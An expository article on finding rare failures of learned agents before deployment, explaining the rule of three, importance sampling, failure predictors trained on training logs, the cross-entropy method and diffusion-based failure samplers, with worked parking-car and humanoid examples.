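# Finding an agent's failures before deployment with failure predictors, generative models and worst-case search

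## Why random testing misses rare failures

Safety validation means finding out, before an autonomous system is deployed, whether and how it will fail. Engineers can sometimes reason directly about rules they wrote by hand, but a learned agent is harder to reason about. Its behaviour comes from training, often by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), and it makes decisions with a neural network that has too many parameters for anyone to read. Engineers therefore run the agent and watch what it does. But an agent good enough to deploy rarely fails, so a tester who picks situations at random can run thousands of them without seeing a failure.

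### A parking agent and its tests

Suppose the agent under test parks a car. It receives camera images and distance readings, and several times a second it sets the steering, throttle and brake. Its policy is the function from those inputs to those settings. Training has finished, and the tester holds the policy fixed.

A scenario is everything the tester sets before or during a run: the width of the bay, the car's starting position and angle, the light, the rain on the lens, whether a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and when. An episode is one run of the agent through one scenario. A failure is an event that the tester has decided in advance must not happen, here any contact between the car and something else. The definition has to be exact enough for the tester to count failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues,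 2020) gives an example for aircraft, in which two planes must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once.

The scenario distribution gives the probability of each scenario. Most parking happens in dry daylight between two stationary cars, and very little happens on an icy ramp. Testers build the distribution from recorded data or expert judgement, and any statement about how often the agent fails depends on it.

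Rare scenarios differ from out-of-distribution ones. If the training simulator occasionally produces ice, an icy ramp is rare but in-distribution, whereas the rolling deck of a ferry is out-of-distribution if every floor in the simulator stood still. An agent that crashes on the ferry has a real weakness, but the crash doesn't add to its failure rate under the training distribution, where ferries have probability zero. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) deliberately kept their tests inside the training distribution, whereas earlier attacks on reinforcement-learning agents had used inputs from outside it.

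### How many episodes it takes

Random testing means drawing scenarios from the distribution, running the agent on each and counting the failures. If the agent fails with probability p in each episode, the chance that N independent episodes all pass is (1 − p)^N. If an agent fails once in 1,000 episodes on average, a tester has a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 episodes and a 5% chance in 3,000. In general, a tester needs at least about 1/ε episodes to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below ε, and about 3/ε for the conventional 95% confidence.

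The same calculation gives an upper bound on the failure probability p after N episodes without a failure. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations on more than 30 patients with no deaths. A parking agent that completes 10,000 episodes without a failure has a 95% upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000. For a fleet that parks a million times a day, that bound allows 300 collisions daily. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 10,000 episodes are too few to show that.

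Road driving requires much lower failure rates. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company should not deploy a car that causes more than one accident per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, it needs about 300 million miles without an at-fault accident to be 95% confident that the car's accident rate is below that limit. The usual practice of averaging an agent's score over a test set does not help. The average converges quickly when all scores lie in a narrow range, but here one crash counts as much as 100 million ordinary miles, and the average does not reflect the risk of a crash until one occurs in the sample.

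In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the rate on American roads, which was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. They would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, because about 96 deaths would have to occur first. The American rate has since fallen slightly, to 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to Potter in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. At that rate, the cars would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

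Waymo has now driven roughly that far. It reported over 270 million fully autonomous miles by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence about the cars' record so far. Ideally, such evidence would inform the decision to deploy, but Waymo gathered it after deployment. The evidence also covers only the scenarios the cars encountered, and Quartz (2026) noted that they keep to pre-mapped urban roads. The rule of three also assumes that the agent doesn't change, so strictly speaking, a developer who retrains the policy has to start counting again.

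Simulation makes each episode easier to run, but random testing still needs just as many episodes to find a rare failure. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoid bodies to stand without falling, using a little under 300,000 episodes for each agent. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random tester would need about 330,000 episodes, more than were used in training, for a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once. The expected wait for the first fall was 77 hours. Evaluations are usually much shorter than training, so most testers would have concluded that this agent does not fall.

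### Finding a failure, finding the likeliest one, and measuring the risk

Testing can have different aims, and Corso and colleagues separate three. Write x for a scenario and p(x) for its probability.

- Falsification, or failure search, looks for any x in which the agent fails.
- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing x with the largest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation, or risk estimation, looks for the sum of p(x) over every failing x (an integral, where scenarios vary continuously).

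Suppose the parking agent has three kinds of failure with very different probabilities. It runs over a scooter lying in the bay on a rainy night, a scenario with probability 1 in 10 million. It clips a low bollard when facing the setting sun, a scenario with probability 1 in 50,000. It also scrapes the wall in 400 slightly different combinations of narrow bay and steep approach, each with probability 1 in a million.

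A search that returns the scooter failure has succeeded at falsification. The engineers have a real fault to repair, but they don't know how often the car will hit things. The bollard is the most likely single failure, 20 times more likely than any one of the scrapes, yet the scrapes together make up about 95% of all collisions. Repairing only the bollard failure would barely change the total risk, which is about 1 in 2,400. A regulator would want to know that total, but engineers can't tell from it what to repair.

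Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that a tester who estimates the failure probability also finds failures and can identify the likeliest one, because the estimation produces a whole distribution of failures. This holds as long as the method has actually reached the likeliest failure. A falsifier, which only searches for failures, can't be relied on to give the likeliest failure or the failure probability, since it can stop at the first failure or return the same one a thousand times. Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, because an efficient risk estimate needs samples from all the kinds of failure the agent has, while a failure search needs only one failure.

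### Testing from the outside

Most of the methods treat the agent as a black box. The tester feeds in a scenario and observes the outcome. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if the tester does not know its internal model or if the model is too complex to reason about explicitly. White-box methods use the system's internals and are hard to apply to large networks. One example is formal verification, which tries to prove that no failure exists.

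Testing a system from the outside is practical because the company doesn't have to reveal how it works. The Stanford AI Lab describes a study of an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which the testers found failures even though they could control only the seed of the simulator's random number generator. But outside testers can learn about a system only by running episodes, and the number of possible episodes is huge. If a pedestrian can do any of ten things at each of 20 moments, the pedestrian's actions alone create 10^20 scenarios.

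How quickly a search finds a failure then depends on what each episode returns. Suppose the tester varies when the pedestrian steps out, and the car passes at 2 metres in one episode, 1.4 in the next and 0.6 in the one after. The shrinking distance shows the tester which way to keep adjusting the timing. If the simulator returns only "pass" or "fail", all three episodes are passes, and the tester has no more guidance for choosing the next timing than for choosing the first.

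Corso and colleagues describe the graded version as a cost function, a number that falls as the agent gets closer to failing and drops below a set threshold when it fails. For collisions, the usual choice is the miss distance, the gap at closest approach. Standard optimisers can then search for failures by minimising the cost. The cross-entropy method, for instance, draws a batch of scenarios, keeps the fraction that came closest to failure, shifts its sampling towards them and repeats with a stricter threshold. If a batch yields only passes, with no measure of how close each came to failure, the method can't choose which scenarios to keep. Moss and colleagues ruled out such methods for this reason, since their system under test, a runway detector, either found the runway in an image or missed it. Uesato and colleagues also decided against the cross-entropy method for the humanoid, where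 they expected it to need significantly more than 300,000 episodes.

A graded signal such as distance to collision can also mislead if near misses and collisions have different causes. The parking car may safely pass within 10 centimetres of a pillar in every tight bay, yet have its only collision in an open space where it overlooks a trailer. An optimiser that minimises distance will settle at the pillar. Corso and colleagues warn about such local minima and prefer algorithms that keep exploring and can escape them.

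### Importance sampling

For risk estimation there is a way to run mostly dangerous scenarios and still get the right failure rate. The tester draws scenarios from a proposal distribution q, chosen to be rich in failures, in place of the true distribution p. Each failure then counts with a weight that corrects for how much the tester has over-represented it:

estimated risk = (1/N) × the sum, over the N episodes, of [p(x) / q(x)] × (1 if the agent failed, 0 if it did not)

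Suppose icy ramps make up 1 in 10,000 parking scenarios, and the agent crashes on half of them and never crashes elsewhere. The true crash risk is 0.00005, so 1,000 random tests have about a 95% chance of producing no crash. If the tester instead puts an icy ramp into half of the tests, each icy episode gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Of 1,000 tests, about 500 are icy and about 250 end in a crash, so the estimated risk is 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005.

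The estimate agrees with the true risk because the weighting cancels q. A failing scenario x comes up with probability q(x) and adds p(x)/q(x) to the sum each time, so its average contribution per draw is q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x). Adding up p(x) over all failing scenarios gives the true risk. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole procedure it is right on average. This is true for any q the tester chooses, provided every failing scenario that can occur under p has some chance of being drawn under q. A failure that q can never draw contributes nothing, which makes the estimate too low on average.

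Risk estimates can be right on average even when almost every campaign's estimate is far off. Suppose the parking agent also hits a pillar whenever low sun shines into the camera, which happens in 1 scenario in 1,000, but the tester, focusing on ice, samples low sun only once in 100,000 tests. Each low-sun test then has a weight of 100. If each campaign has 1,000 tests, about 99 campaigns in 100 will miss this failure and give a risk estimate some 20 times too low. The remaining one will find it and give an estimate of about 0.1, nearly 100 times too high. A good proposal distribution avoids this by sampling all the failures often, but designing one requires the tester to know roughly where they are.

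Researchers disagree about how to find an agent's rare failures. Some argue that earlier, weaker versions of the agent failed often and in related ways during training, so a failure predictor fitted to those episodes can choose the tests. Others train a generative model, which learns a distribution from examples, to produce new failure scenarios on demand. Advocates of worst-case analysis ignore probabilities and use an optimiser to search for the scenario in which the agent does worst, however rare.

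## Letting a predictor learned during training choose the tests

An agent that almost never fails in tests has usually failed many times during training, and its training log records those failures. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed training a failure predictor on that log and using it to choose the tests. They presented the method at ICLR 2019, and others have since built on it. Biagiola and Tonella (2023) used it as the state-of-the-art baseline for their own tool in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*.

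This approach is appealing mainly because the predictor needs no data beyond the episodes already run in training, and scoring a scenario takes a tiny fraction of the time that running an episode takes. An inaccurate score can waste a test, but it can't produce a false alarm, because the tester still runs the real agent on the chosen scenario and counts only failures that occur in that run.

### What the predictor estimates

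Let f(x) be the probability that the agent under test fails in scenario x. In this work, a scenario is a starting condition, such as the shape of the track for a driving agent or the initial pose of a simulated body. Even with a fixed policy, f(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because each episode contains randomness that the tester neither sets nor sees, such as sensor noise or a slipping wheel. If the parking agent starts twice from the same spot on the same icy ramp, it may crash once and park once. The agent's overall failure risk is the average of f(x) over the scenario distribution.

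The true f is unknown, so the failure predictor is a neural network that approximates it. Uesato and colleagues call this network an adversarial value function, after the value functions of reinforcement learning, which predict how well an agent will do from a given state.

### Learning from weaker agents

When failures are rare, running the finished agent many times and labeling each episode "pass" or "fail" doesn't produce enough failures to train such a network. A training set of 100,000 episodes with the median humanoid would contain about one fall, and the network would learn to predict "pass" every time.

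Uesato and colleagues instead use what they call a continuation approach. They learn about the reliable agent from related agents that fail more often, and the most convenient ones are earlier versions of the same agent from training. The procedure has four steps.

1. During training, the developer logs each episode's starting condition and outcome. The log also records how far training had progressed and how much exploration noise was in use, meaning the random disturbance that developers add to an agent's actions so that it tries new things.
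2. The developer drops the beginning of the log, when the agent failed at nearly everything and its failures said little about which scenarios are hard. Out of roughly 270,000 episodes per agent, Uesato and colleagues kept the last 150,000 for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.
3. A network learns to predict the outcome from the starting condition and two further numbers, the training stage and the noise level, each as a fraction of its maximum.
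4. To score a new scenario for the finished agent, the tester enters it with the stage set to the end of training and the noise set to zero.

The two extra inputs help the network distinguish a scenario's difficulty from the weakness of the agent that met it. Early in training, a parking agent may hit the wall of a wide, dry bay because it can't steer yet. Given the stage of training, the network can learn that wide bays soon stop causing failures while narrow ones continue to. The network needs the noise level for the same reason, because an agent whose steering jerks at random will crash in places where the undisturbed agent would not. The humanoid trained with noise levels ranging from none to a standard deviation of 0.4. *BlinkMimic* (2026), which describes a fast way to train humanoids to follow recorded movements, warns that failure counts from training reflect a noisy, randomised policy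 and not the deployed one. Its developers therefore run the deployment version separately to find out where it fails. Uesato and colleagues instead keep the noisy data and let the network account for the noise.

A simplified case shows why old failures can be informative about a much better agent. Suppose the chance of failure splits into two factors:

f(x, agent) = g(x) × h(agent)

Here g measures how hard the scenario is and h how weak the agent is. Suppose g is 0.5 for a narrow, icy bay and 0.005 for a wide, dry one. A half-trained parking agent with h = 0.4 crashes in 20% of the narrow bays and 0.2% of the wide ones. The finished agent, with h = 0.0004, crashes in 0.02% of the narrow bays and 0.0002% of the wide ones. A tester can learn that narrow bays are about 100 times as dangerous from a few thousand episodes with the half-trained agent, but would need millions with the finished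 one.

If the network learns nothing about h, it gives the finished agent the same scores as the half-trained agent, all 1,000 times too high. The narrow bay still ranks first. A tester who samples scenarios in proportion to their scores, or to any power of them, picks each scenario with the same probability as if the scores were correct, because the constant factor cancels when the proportions are scaled to add up to 1. The predictor has to get the shape of f right, meaning how the danger varies between scenarios, but not the overall level of danger, which is measured by running the agent.

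Real agents don't split so neatly. Training may fix an agent's trouble with ice but not its trouble with narrow bays, or it may introduce a failure that the weaker versions never had. The stage input may help the network learn gradual changes of this kind. Later researchers have directly tested how far a finished agent's failures follow from its earlier ones.

The humanoid's log contained few failures by the strongest versions, so Uesato and colleagues gave its predictor a design that makes the most of each one. To score a pose, it looks up the 32 most similar poses in the log, weights each by its similarity and computes

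score = (b + total weight of the poses that led to a fall) / (2b + total weight of all 32)

where b is a small number that the network learns. If none of the 32 is at all similar, the weights are close to zero and the score is about one half. That is far above the score of a pose whose close neighbours all passed, so the predictor steers some tests towards poses unlike anything in the log.

### Searching for a failure

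To search for failures, the tester draws n scenarios from the scenario distribution, scores each with the predictor and runs the agent on the one with the highest score. The tester repeats this with n new scenarios each time until the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues used n = 1,000 for driving and n = 10,000 for the humanoid.

Running only the scenario with the highest f anywhere would be best if the predictor were perfect, but it is risky when the predictor is imperfect. An unrestricted optimiser tends to end up where the predictor most overestimates the chance of failure, and it would return there after the agent passed the test. Drawing fresh scenarios for each test forces some variety and keeps every test inside the scenario distribution. The larger n is, the more the tester relies on the predictor. With n = 1 the procedure is random testing, and with n = 1,000 each test comes from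 roughly the top thousandth of the scores. If the scores carry no information, the top scorer is a random scenario, so the tester loses only the time spent on scoring.

### Estimating the risk

Risk estimation needs importance sampling, which requires a proposal distribution with known weights. Uesato and colleagues build one by rejection sampling. The tester draws a scenario x from the scenario distribution p, accepts it with probability √f(x), and draws again after a rejection. The agent runs only on accepted scenarios.

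Accepted scenarios then follow the proposal distribution q(x) = p(x)√f(x) / Z, where Z is the fraction of draws that the tester accepts on average. The weight of a failure is p(x)/q(x), which works out as Z/√f(x), so over N episodes:

estimated risk = (Z/N) × the sum of 1/√f(x) over the episodes in which the agent failed

The probability p(x) cancels out, which helps because testers can often draw scenarios without being able to calculate how probable each one is. The humanoid's starting poses came from recordings of another agent, and there is no formula for the probability of a pose. The tester can estimate Z by scoring a very large batch of scenarios, without running any episodes. A poor predictor makes the importance-sampling estimate less precise, but the estimate is still unbiased provided f(x) is above zero wherever the agent can fail.

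### Why the square root

It may seem more natural to accept scenarios in proportion to f itself. The square root comes from minimising the variance of the estimate.

The estimate is an average of N independent terms, one per episode. Each term is the weight p(x)/q(x) if the agent failed and 0 if it passed. The variance of the estimate is 1/N times the difference between the average squared term and the squared risk. The risk is whatever it is, so the tester can only reduce the average squared term. A scenario x comes up with probability q(x), and then with probability f(x) contributes the squared weight. Summing over scenarios gives

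average squared term = sum of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)]² × f(x) = sum of p(x)² f(x) / q(x)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (sum of ab)² is at most (sum of a²) × (sum of b²), with equality only when a and b are proportional. Take a = p(x)√f(x) / √q(x) and b = √q(x). Their product is p(x)√f(x), and the sum of b² is 1 because q is a probability distribution. Therefore

sum of p(x)² f(x) / q(x) ≥ (sum of p(x)√f(x))²

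The right-hand side doesn't contain q, so it is a lower bound for every proposal distribution. The two sides are equal when a is proportional to b, that is, when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x).

The rule is older than its use on learned agents. Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, proved a more general version and applied it to the reliability of wind turbines. Their method uses some of the available simulation runs as pilots to learn where failures happen. A very reliable agent would pass nearly all of those pilot runs, so Uesato and colleagues learn where failures happen from the training log instead.

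In the classical theory of rare events, the scenario fully determines the outcome, so f is always 0 or 1. This makes √f equal to f, so the best proposal is the failure distribution. The square root matters only when chance during the episode also affects the outcome.

### A worked example

Suppose 1% of scenarios are hard and the agent fails in them with probability 0.01. In the other 99% it fails with probability 0.000001. Its overall failure probability is about 0.000101, or 1 failure in 9,900 episodes, and nearly all of that comes from the hard scenarios. Assume the predictor outputs these failure probabilities exactly and the tester draws a million candidate scenarios.

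| | Hard scenarios | Easy scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates drawn | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Chance of failure, f | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Chance of acceptance, √f | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Candidates accepted | 1,000 | 990 |
| Weight of one failure, Z/√f | 0.0199 | 1.99 |

About half of the 1,990 accepted tests are hard, although hard scenarios make up 1% of the distribution. The agent fails about 10 of the 1,990. In the same number of random tests it would fail 0.2 times on average, so failures are about 50 times as common among the accepted tests.

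The gain in precision is smaller. The average squared term is about 0.000101 under random testing and 0.000004 under the new proposal, so the tester needs about 25 times fewer runs for the same variance. Bringing the standard error down to a tenth of the risk takes about 990,000 random episodes or 39,000 chosen ones. The saving is 25-fold rather than 50-fold because of the easy scenarios. They produce a failure only about once in 2 million tests, but each of those failures counts 100 times as much as a hard one, so the easy scenarios add as much variance as the hard ones.

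Accepting scenarios in proportion to f would put 99% of the tests on hard scenarios and make failures almost 100 times as frequent as in random testing, but the variance would be exactly the same. A failure in an easy scenario would turn up once in 100 million tests and carry a weight of about 100. As with the low-sun crashes, almost every campaign would miss such failures, and a campaign that found one would greatly overestimate the risk.

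All this assumes that the predictor is accurate. To allow for errors, Uesato and colleagues replace the square root with an adjustable exponent α and accept each scenario with probability f(x)^α. At α = 0 the tester accepts every scenario, which is random testing. At α = ½ the proposal is the best one for an exact predictor, and larger values concentrate the tests more on high scores. They suggest a larger α if the predictor overestimates the danger and a smaller one if it underestimates it. Multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change the proposal, so only uneven errors matter. If some safe scenarios score too high, a larger α reduces the share of tests they receive, and if some dangerous scenarios score too low, a smaller α increases theirs.

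Another safeguard is to choose some tests at random, without regard to the predictor's score. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small share of its scenarios. If a fraction ε of all tests is random, every scenario has some chance of selection, and no scenario's weight can exceed 1/ε. The estimate then stays unbiased even where the predictor predicts no danger, though a tester who runs few tests may still miss a whole kind of failure.

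### How much faster the predictor found failures

Uesato and colleagues tried the method on two simulated tasks, with five separately trained agents in each. In the driving task, an agent drives a racing car alone around a track described by 12 numbers, and fails if the car touches a wall. In the humanoid task, the body counts as fallen once its head drops below 0.7 metres. The starting poses came only from recordings that didn't end in a fall, so a body had stayed upright from every pose.

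They had deliberately made failures rare in both agents. Extra training on tracks with sharper turns, for example, had cut the driving agent's failure rate about 20-fold. To measure accurately how many episodes random testing needs to find a failure, they ran 5 million random episodes per agent, far more than would normally be practical in real testing.

| Episodes to the first failure | Predictor: median (range) | Random testing: median (range) |
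|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3 to 11) | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) |
| Humanoid | 33 (19 to 56) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |

The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a median factor of 198 across the driving agents and about 3,100 across the humanoid agents. With the predictor, every humanoid agent fell within 56 episodes. The time saving is smaller because the predictor has to be trained first. Finding the humanoid's first fall took 77 hours without the predictor, compared with 70 minutes of training and 6 minutes of testing with it, which is 61 times faster overall. The predictor only has to be trained once, so for a tester who wants many failures, the time saving would be closer to the saving in episodes.

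The speed-up held across a hundredfold range of n. Uesato and colleagues had fixed n in advance, and when they later screened ten times as many candidates per test, the median fell to 3 episodes in driving and 11 for the humanoid. With a tenth as many candidates, it rose to 23 and 173, still far below random testing. The improvement with heavier selection is a good sign for the predictor, because if its highest scores had been mostly errors, picking more extreme ones would have slowed the search.

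Uesato and colleagues checked whether the network does more than remember old failures by comparing it with a simpler method. This method replays the starting conditions on which the agent failed during training, beginning with the failures that involved the least noise. In driving, it found no failures in any run. For the humanoid, it found none in one run out of five, and in the median case it needed about 10,000 episodes, some 300 times as many as the predictor. The agent had by then learned to cope with the logged scenarios, but not with everything like them. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such out-of-date failure records stale labels. The logged failures were therefore nearly useless as tests, but the predictor could still use the pattern across them to find new scenarios in which the finished agent failed. This comparison is the best evidence in Uesato and colleagues'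 paper for the continuation approach.

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a DeepMind overview by Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), presented the predictor as complementary to a method that had searched directly for mazes where a navigation agent fails.

### Measuring the risk and choosing an agent

For risk estimation, Uesato and colleagues asked how many episodes it takes to get within a factor of 3 of the true failure rate with 95% confidence. In driving, it took 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 with random testing. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 with the predictor and 510,000 with random testing.

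These savings, about 15-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than the savings in failure search. A search can spend every test on the scenarios rated most likely to fail and stop at the first failure, whereas a risk estimate has to account for all the scenarios, including those with middling scores, and needs many failures for a stable average. Still, the 34-fold saving cuts the number of episodes needed for the humanoid from 510,000, almost twice as many as its training took, to 15,000, about a twentieth as many.

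Estimates that need fewer test episodes also make it practical to compare agents. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of a humanoid agent, spaced evenly over its training, and tried to pick the most reliable, using the same number of test episodes for each version. They did this five times with random testing and five times with predictor-based estimates. The median pick fell once in 30,000 episodes with random testing and once in 100,000 with the predictor. All five versions picked with the predictor were more reliable than any picked by random testing.

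The last version in the training run fell once in 50,000 episodes. It was more reliable than the version random testing would have chosen, but it fell twice as often as the predictor's choice. Reliability fluctuated during training, probably because falls had become so rare that the agent had almost none to learn from. To measure the reliability of all 50 versions, Uesato and colleagues ran each for 160,000 random episodes, a total of 8 million episodes and 231 days of processor time. Two versions never fell, so their true failure rates remain unknown.

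### From simulators to a robot arm

Both 2018 tasks ran in simulators, where a tester can repeat an episode millions of times. On a physical robot, every episode takes minutes of someone's time, so a method that saves episodes should be more useful. He and colleagues tried a version of the recipe on a robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. They trained a small predictor on 99 labelled attempts, using object positions taken from the camera image as input, and used its scores to choose 50 test trials. Their predictor learns from the current policy's own failures instead of those of weaker agents. This was feasible because the arm's policy failed often, in an estimated 11% of attempts.

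The 95% interval around that figure runs from about 6% to 17%. Fifty random trials at the same failure rate would have given a margin of roughly 9 percentage points either way, and the predictor narrowed that to about 5. The gain was modest because the weights were so uneven that, by a standard measure, the 50 trials were equivalent to about 12 equally weighted ones.

He and colleagues also tested a simulated four-legged robot that stumbles on uneven ground in about 3.6 of every 10,000 episodes. At that rate, collecting 100 failures takes about 280,000 random episodes. They based their estimate on about 120,000 weighted episodes. They describe the predictor's output as a ranking score, not a calibrated probability. A ranking score is enough here because the weights correct for how the tester chose the scenarios. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal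 and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea of learning from a related but less safe system to language models, where it cut the number of samples 10- to 20-fold.

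## Training a generative model to produce failure scenarios

A failure predictor only scores scenarios, so the tester has to supply the candidates. Uesato and colleagues drew 10,000 candidates for each test of the humanoid. Drawing candidates this way works well when a scenario is a starting pose or 12 numbers describing a track, but less well when the tester also sets what happens during the run, such as the error in a sensor reading at each of 200 moments, because very few random sequences of errors are dangerous. A generative model produces dangerous scenarios directly. Ideally, it samples from the failure distribution, so that each kind of failure appears in the same proportion as in use.

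Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that optimisers tend to converge on a single failure, usually the most extreme or the most likely one. For the parking agent, an optimiser could return only the bollard failure, whereas most samples from the failure distribution would be among the 400 wall scrapes, which are the main problem. But the scooter failure would appear only once in about 4,200 samples, so sampling is a slow way to find the rarest failures.

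Peltomäki and Porres (2024), in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, add that finding several different failures helps engineers identify the root cause. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, consider it trivial to show that a car in a city can fail. They want to know how often it fails and which failures are most likely.

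The failure distribution is also the best proposal for risk estimation when the scenario fully determines the outcome. It gives a failing scenario x the probability q(x) = p(x)/P, where P is the agent's total failure probability. Every sample is a failure with weight p(x)/q(x) = P, so a single run would give the exact risk. The tester can't compute q without knowing P, but the closer a proposal distribution is to q, the fewer runs the estimate needs.

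### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method approaches the failure distribution in stages, using a simple proposal such as a bell curve.

1. The tester draws a batch of scenarios from the current proposal, which at first is the scenario distribution.
2. The agent runs on each scenario, and the tester records how close it came to failing.
3. The tester keeps the closest runs, say the top 10%. The mildest of these sets the threshold.
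4. The tester fits a new proposal to the kept scenarios, weighting each by p(x)/q(x) so that plausible ones count for more.
5. The tester repeats the process with the new proposal until the threshold reaches actual failure.

Suppose the error in the parking agent's distance sensor follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the agent hits the wall whenever the reading is more than 4 standard deviations too long. That happens about once in 32,000 episodes. In a first batch of 1,000 episodes, the 100 largest errors exceed roughly 1.3 standard deviations and average about 1.8. The tester moves the centre of the curve to 1.8 and keeps its width. In the second batch, the 100 largest errors exceed about 3, and their weighted average is about 3.3. In a third batch, centred on 3.3, about a quarter of the episodes end in a collision. Random testing would probably have produced no collisions in 3,000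 episodes.

Cross-entropy measures how badly the proposal matches the failure distribution, and step 4 minimises an estimate of it. If the proposal is a bell curve, this means setting its mean and variance to the weighted mean and variance of the kept scenarios.

Step 3 fails if each run returns only a pass or a fail, as with Uesato and colleagues' humanoid. Advocates of generative methods reply that testers can usually measure severity on a graded scale, such as how far a pendulum leaned. In these papers the measure is usually a margin, which shrinks to zero as the agent approaches failure. Software can compute the margin if engineers write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language. For the requirement that a car stays below 120 for 30 seconds, the margin is the smallest gap between its speed and 120 during that time.

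Corso and colleagues warn that such margins can change abruptly, and that variables with large numerical values can dominate them. Peltomäki and Porres acknowledge that their generator would probably stop improving if the margin took only a few values. The reply therefore works only where near misses can be measured, which rules out systems like Moss and colleagues' runway detector.

A bell curve also has only one peak, so it may capture only one of several unrelated ways an agent can fail. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tested a controller that balances a pendulum while random forces push it left or right. The cross-entropy method learned to push in only one direction. Its estimates of the failure probability were 54% too low on average, roughly as one would expect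 if it missed one of two equally likely failures. The estimates also varied little across ten trials, so repeating the procedure would not have alerted a tester to the error.

### Diffusion-based failure samplers

A diffusion model can represent several separate kinds of failure at once. During training, a program takes an example and adds a little random noise to it in many small steps, until only noise remains. A neural network learns to undo one step at a time. To generate a new example, the program starts from fresh noise and applies the network repeatedly. Many image generators work this way. In failure sampling, an example is a sequence of disturbances, such as the sensor error at each moment of an episode. One noising step turns the sequence x at step k − 1 into

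x at step k = √(1 − β) × (x at step k − 1) + √β × noise

where β is a small number that sets how much noise the step adds. Different starting noise can lead to very different sequences, so one model can produce falls to the left and falls to the right.

The network normally needs many examples of what it should generate, but the tester starts with no failures. Delecki and colleagues solve this with a staged loop like the one in the cross-entropy method. Their network also takes a target margin as input, so the tester can request a near miss or a collision.

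1. The tester draws disturbance sequences from the scenario distribution, runs the agent on them and trains the network on the sequences and their margins.
2. The network generates new sequences for target margins spread evenly between the current threshold and failure.
3. The agent runs on these sequences, and the tester records the actual margins, which may differ from the targets.
4. The tester lowers the threshold to the median of the new margins and adds all the runs to the data.
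5. The network trains again on the runs that came close enough to failure, and the loop continues until the threshold reaches failure.

The target margin speeds up learning. On a simple two-dimensional problem, the loop took four rounds on average with it and eight without it.

Delecki and colleagues tested five simulated problems. One was a lunar lander with errors in its perceived position and tilt at 200 moments, so each scenario has 400 numbers. The lander misses its pad about once in 1.8 million landings. To collect true failures for comparison, they ran 2 billion random landings, which would take one processor core 520 days. The diffusion sampler trained on 100,000 landings. Random testing with that many landings would most likely have found no failures. After training, two thirds of the landings the sampler generated were failures.

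Coverage was the share of 1,000 true failures that had at least one generated failure within a small neighbourhood. The diffusion sampler covered 88%. A cross-entropy method with two bell curves found no failures. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to find a likely failure, produced failures in 91% of its landings but covered only 3% of the true failures. A tester who compared only failure rates would have chosen adaptive stress testing, even though its failures were nearly all alike.

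The comparison with true failures matters because the training loop isn't guaranteed to produce failures in the right proportions. Unlike step 4 of the cross-entropy method, it doesn't weight runs by their probability. The share of generated landings that fail also doesn't measure risk, because a good sampler would produce a high share whether the lander fails once in a thousand landings or once in a billion. To estimate the risk, the tester would have to calculate each sequence's probability under the diffusion model and weight the failures accordingly.

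### The four-way intersection

The lander always started from the same state, but *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to varying starting states. In its simulation, a car enters an intersection from the south while a second car arrives from any of the four directions. The cars' positions, speeds and destinations vary from run to run. During each run, the first car receives 23 noisy measurements of the second car's position and velocity. The diffusion model takes the starting state and generates the errors in all 23 measurements. The smallest distance between the cars serves as the severity measure.

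The group trained a separate model for each direction of arrival, which took 16 to 90 hours on one graphics card. For comparison, they spent three weeks running about 770 million random simulations on a computer cluster, until they had at least 1,000 true collisions for each direction.

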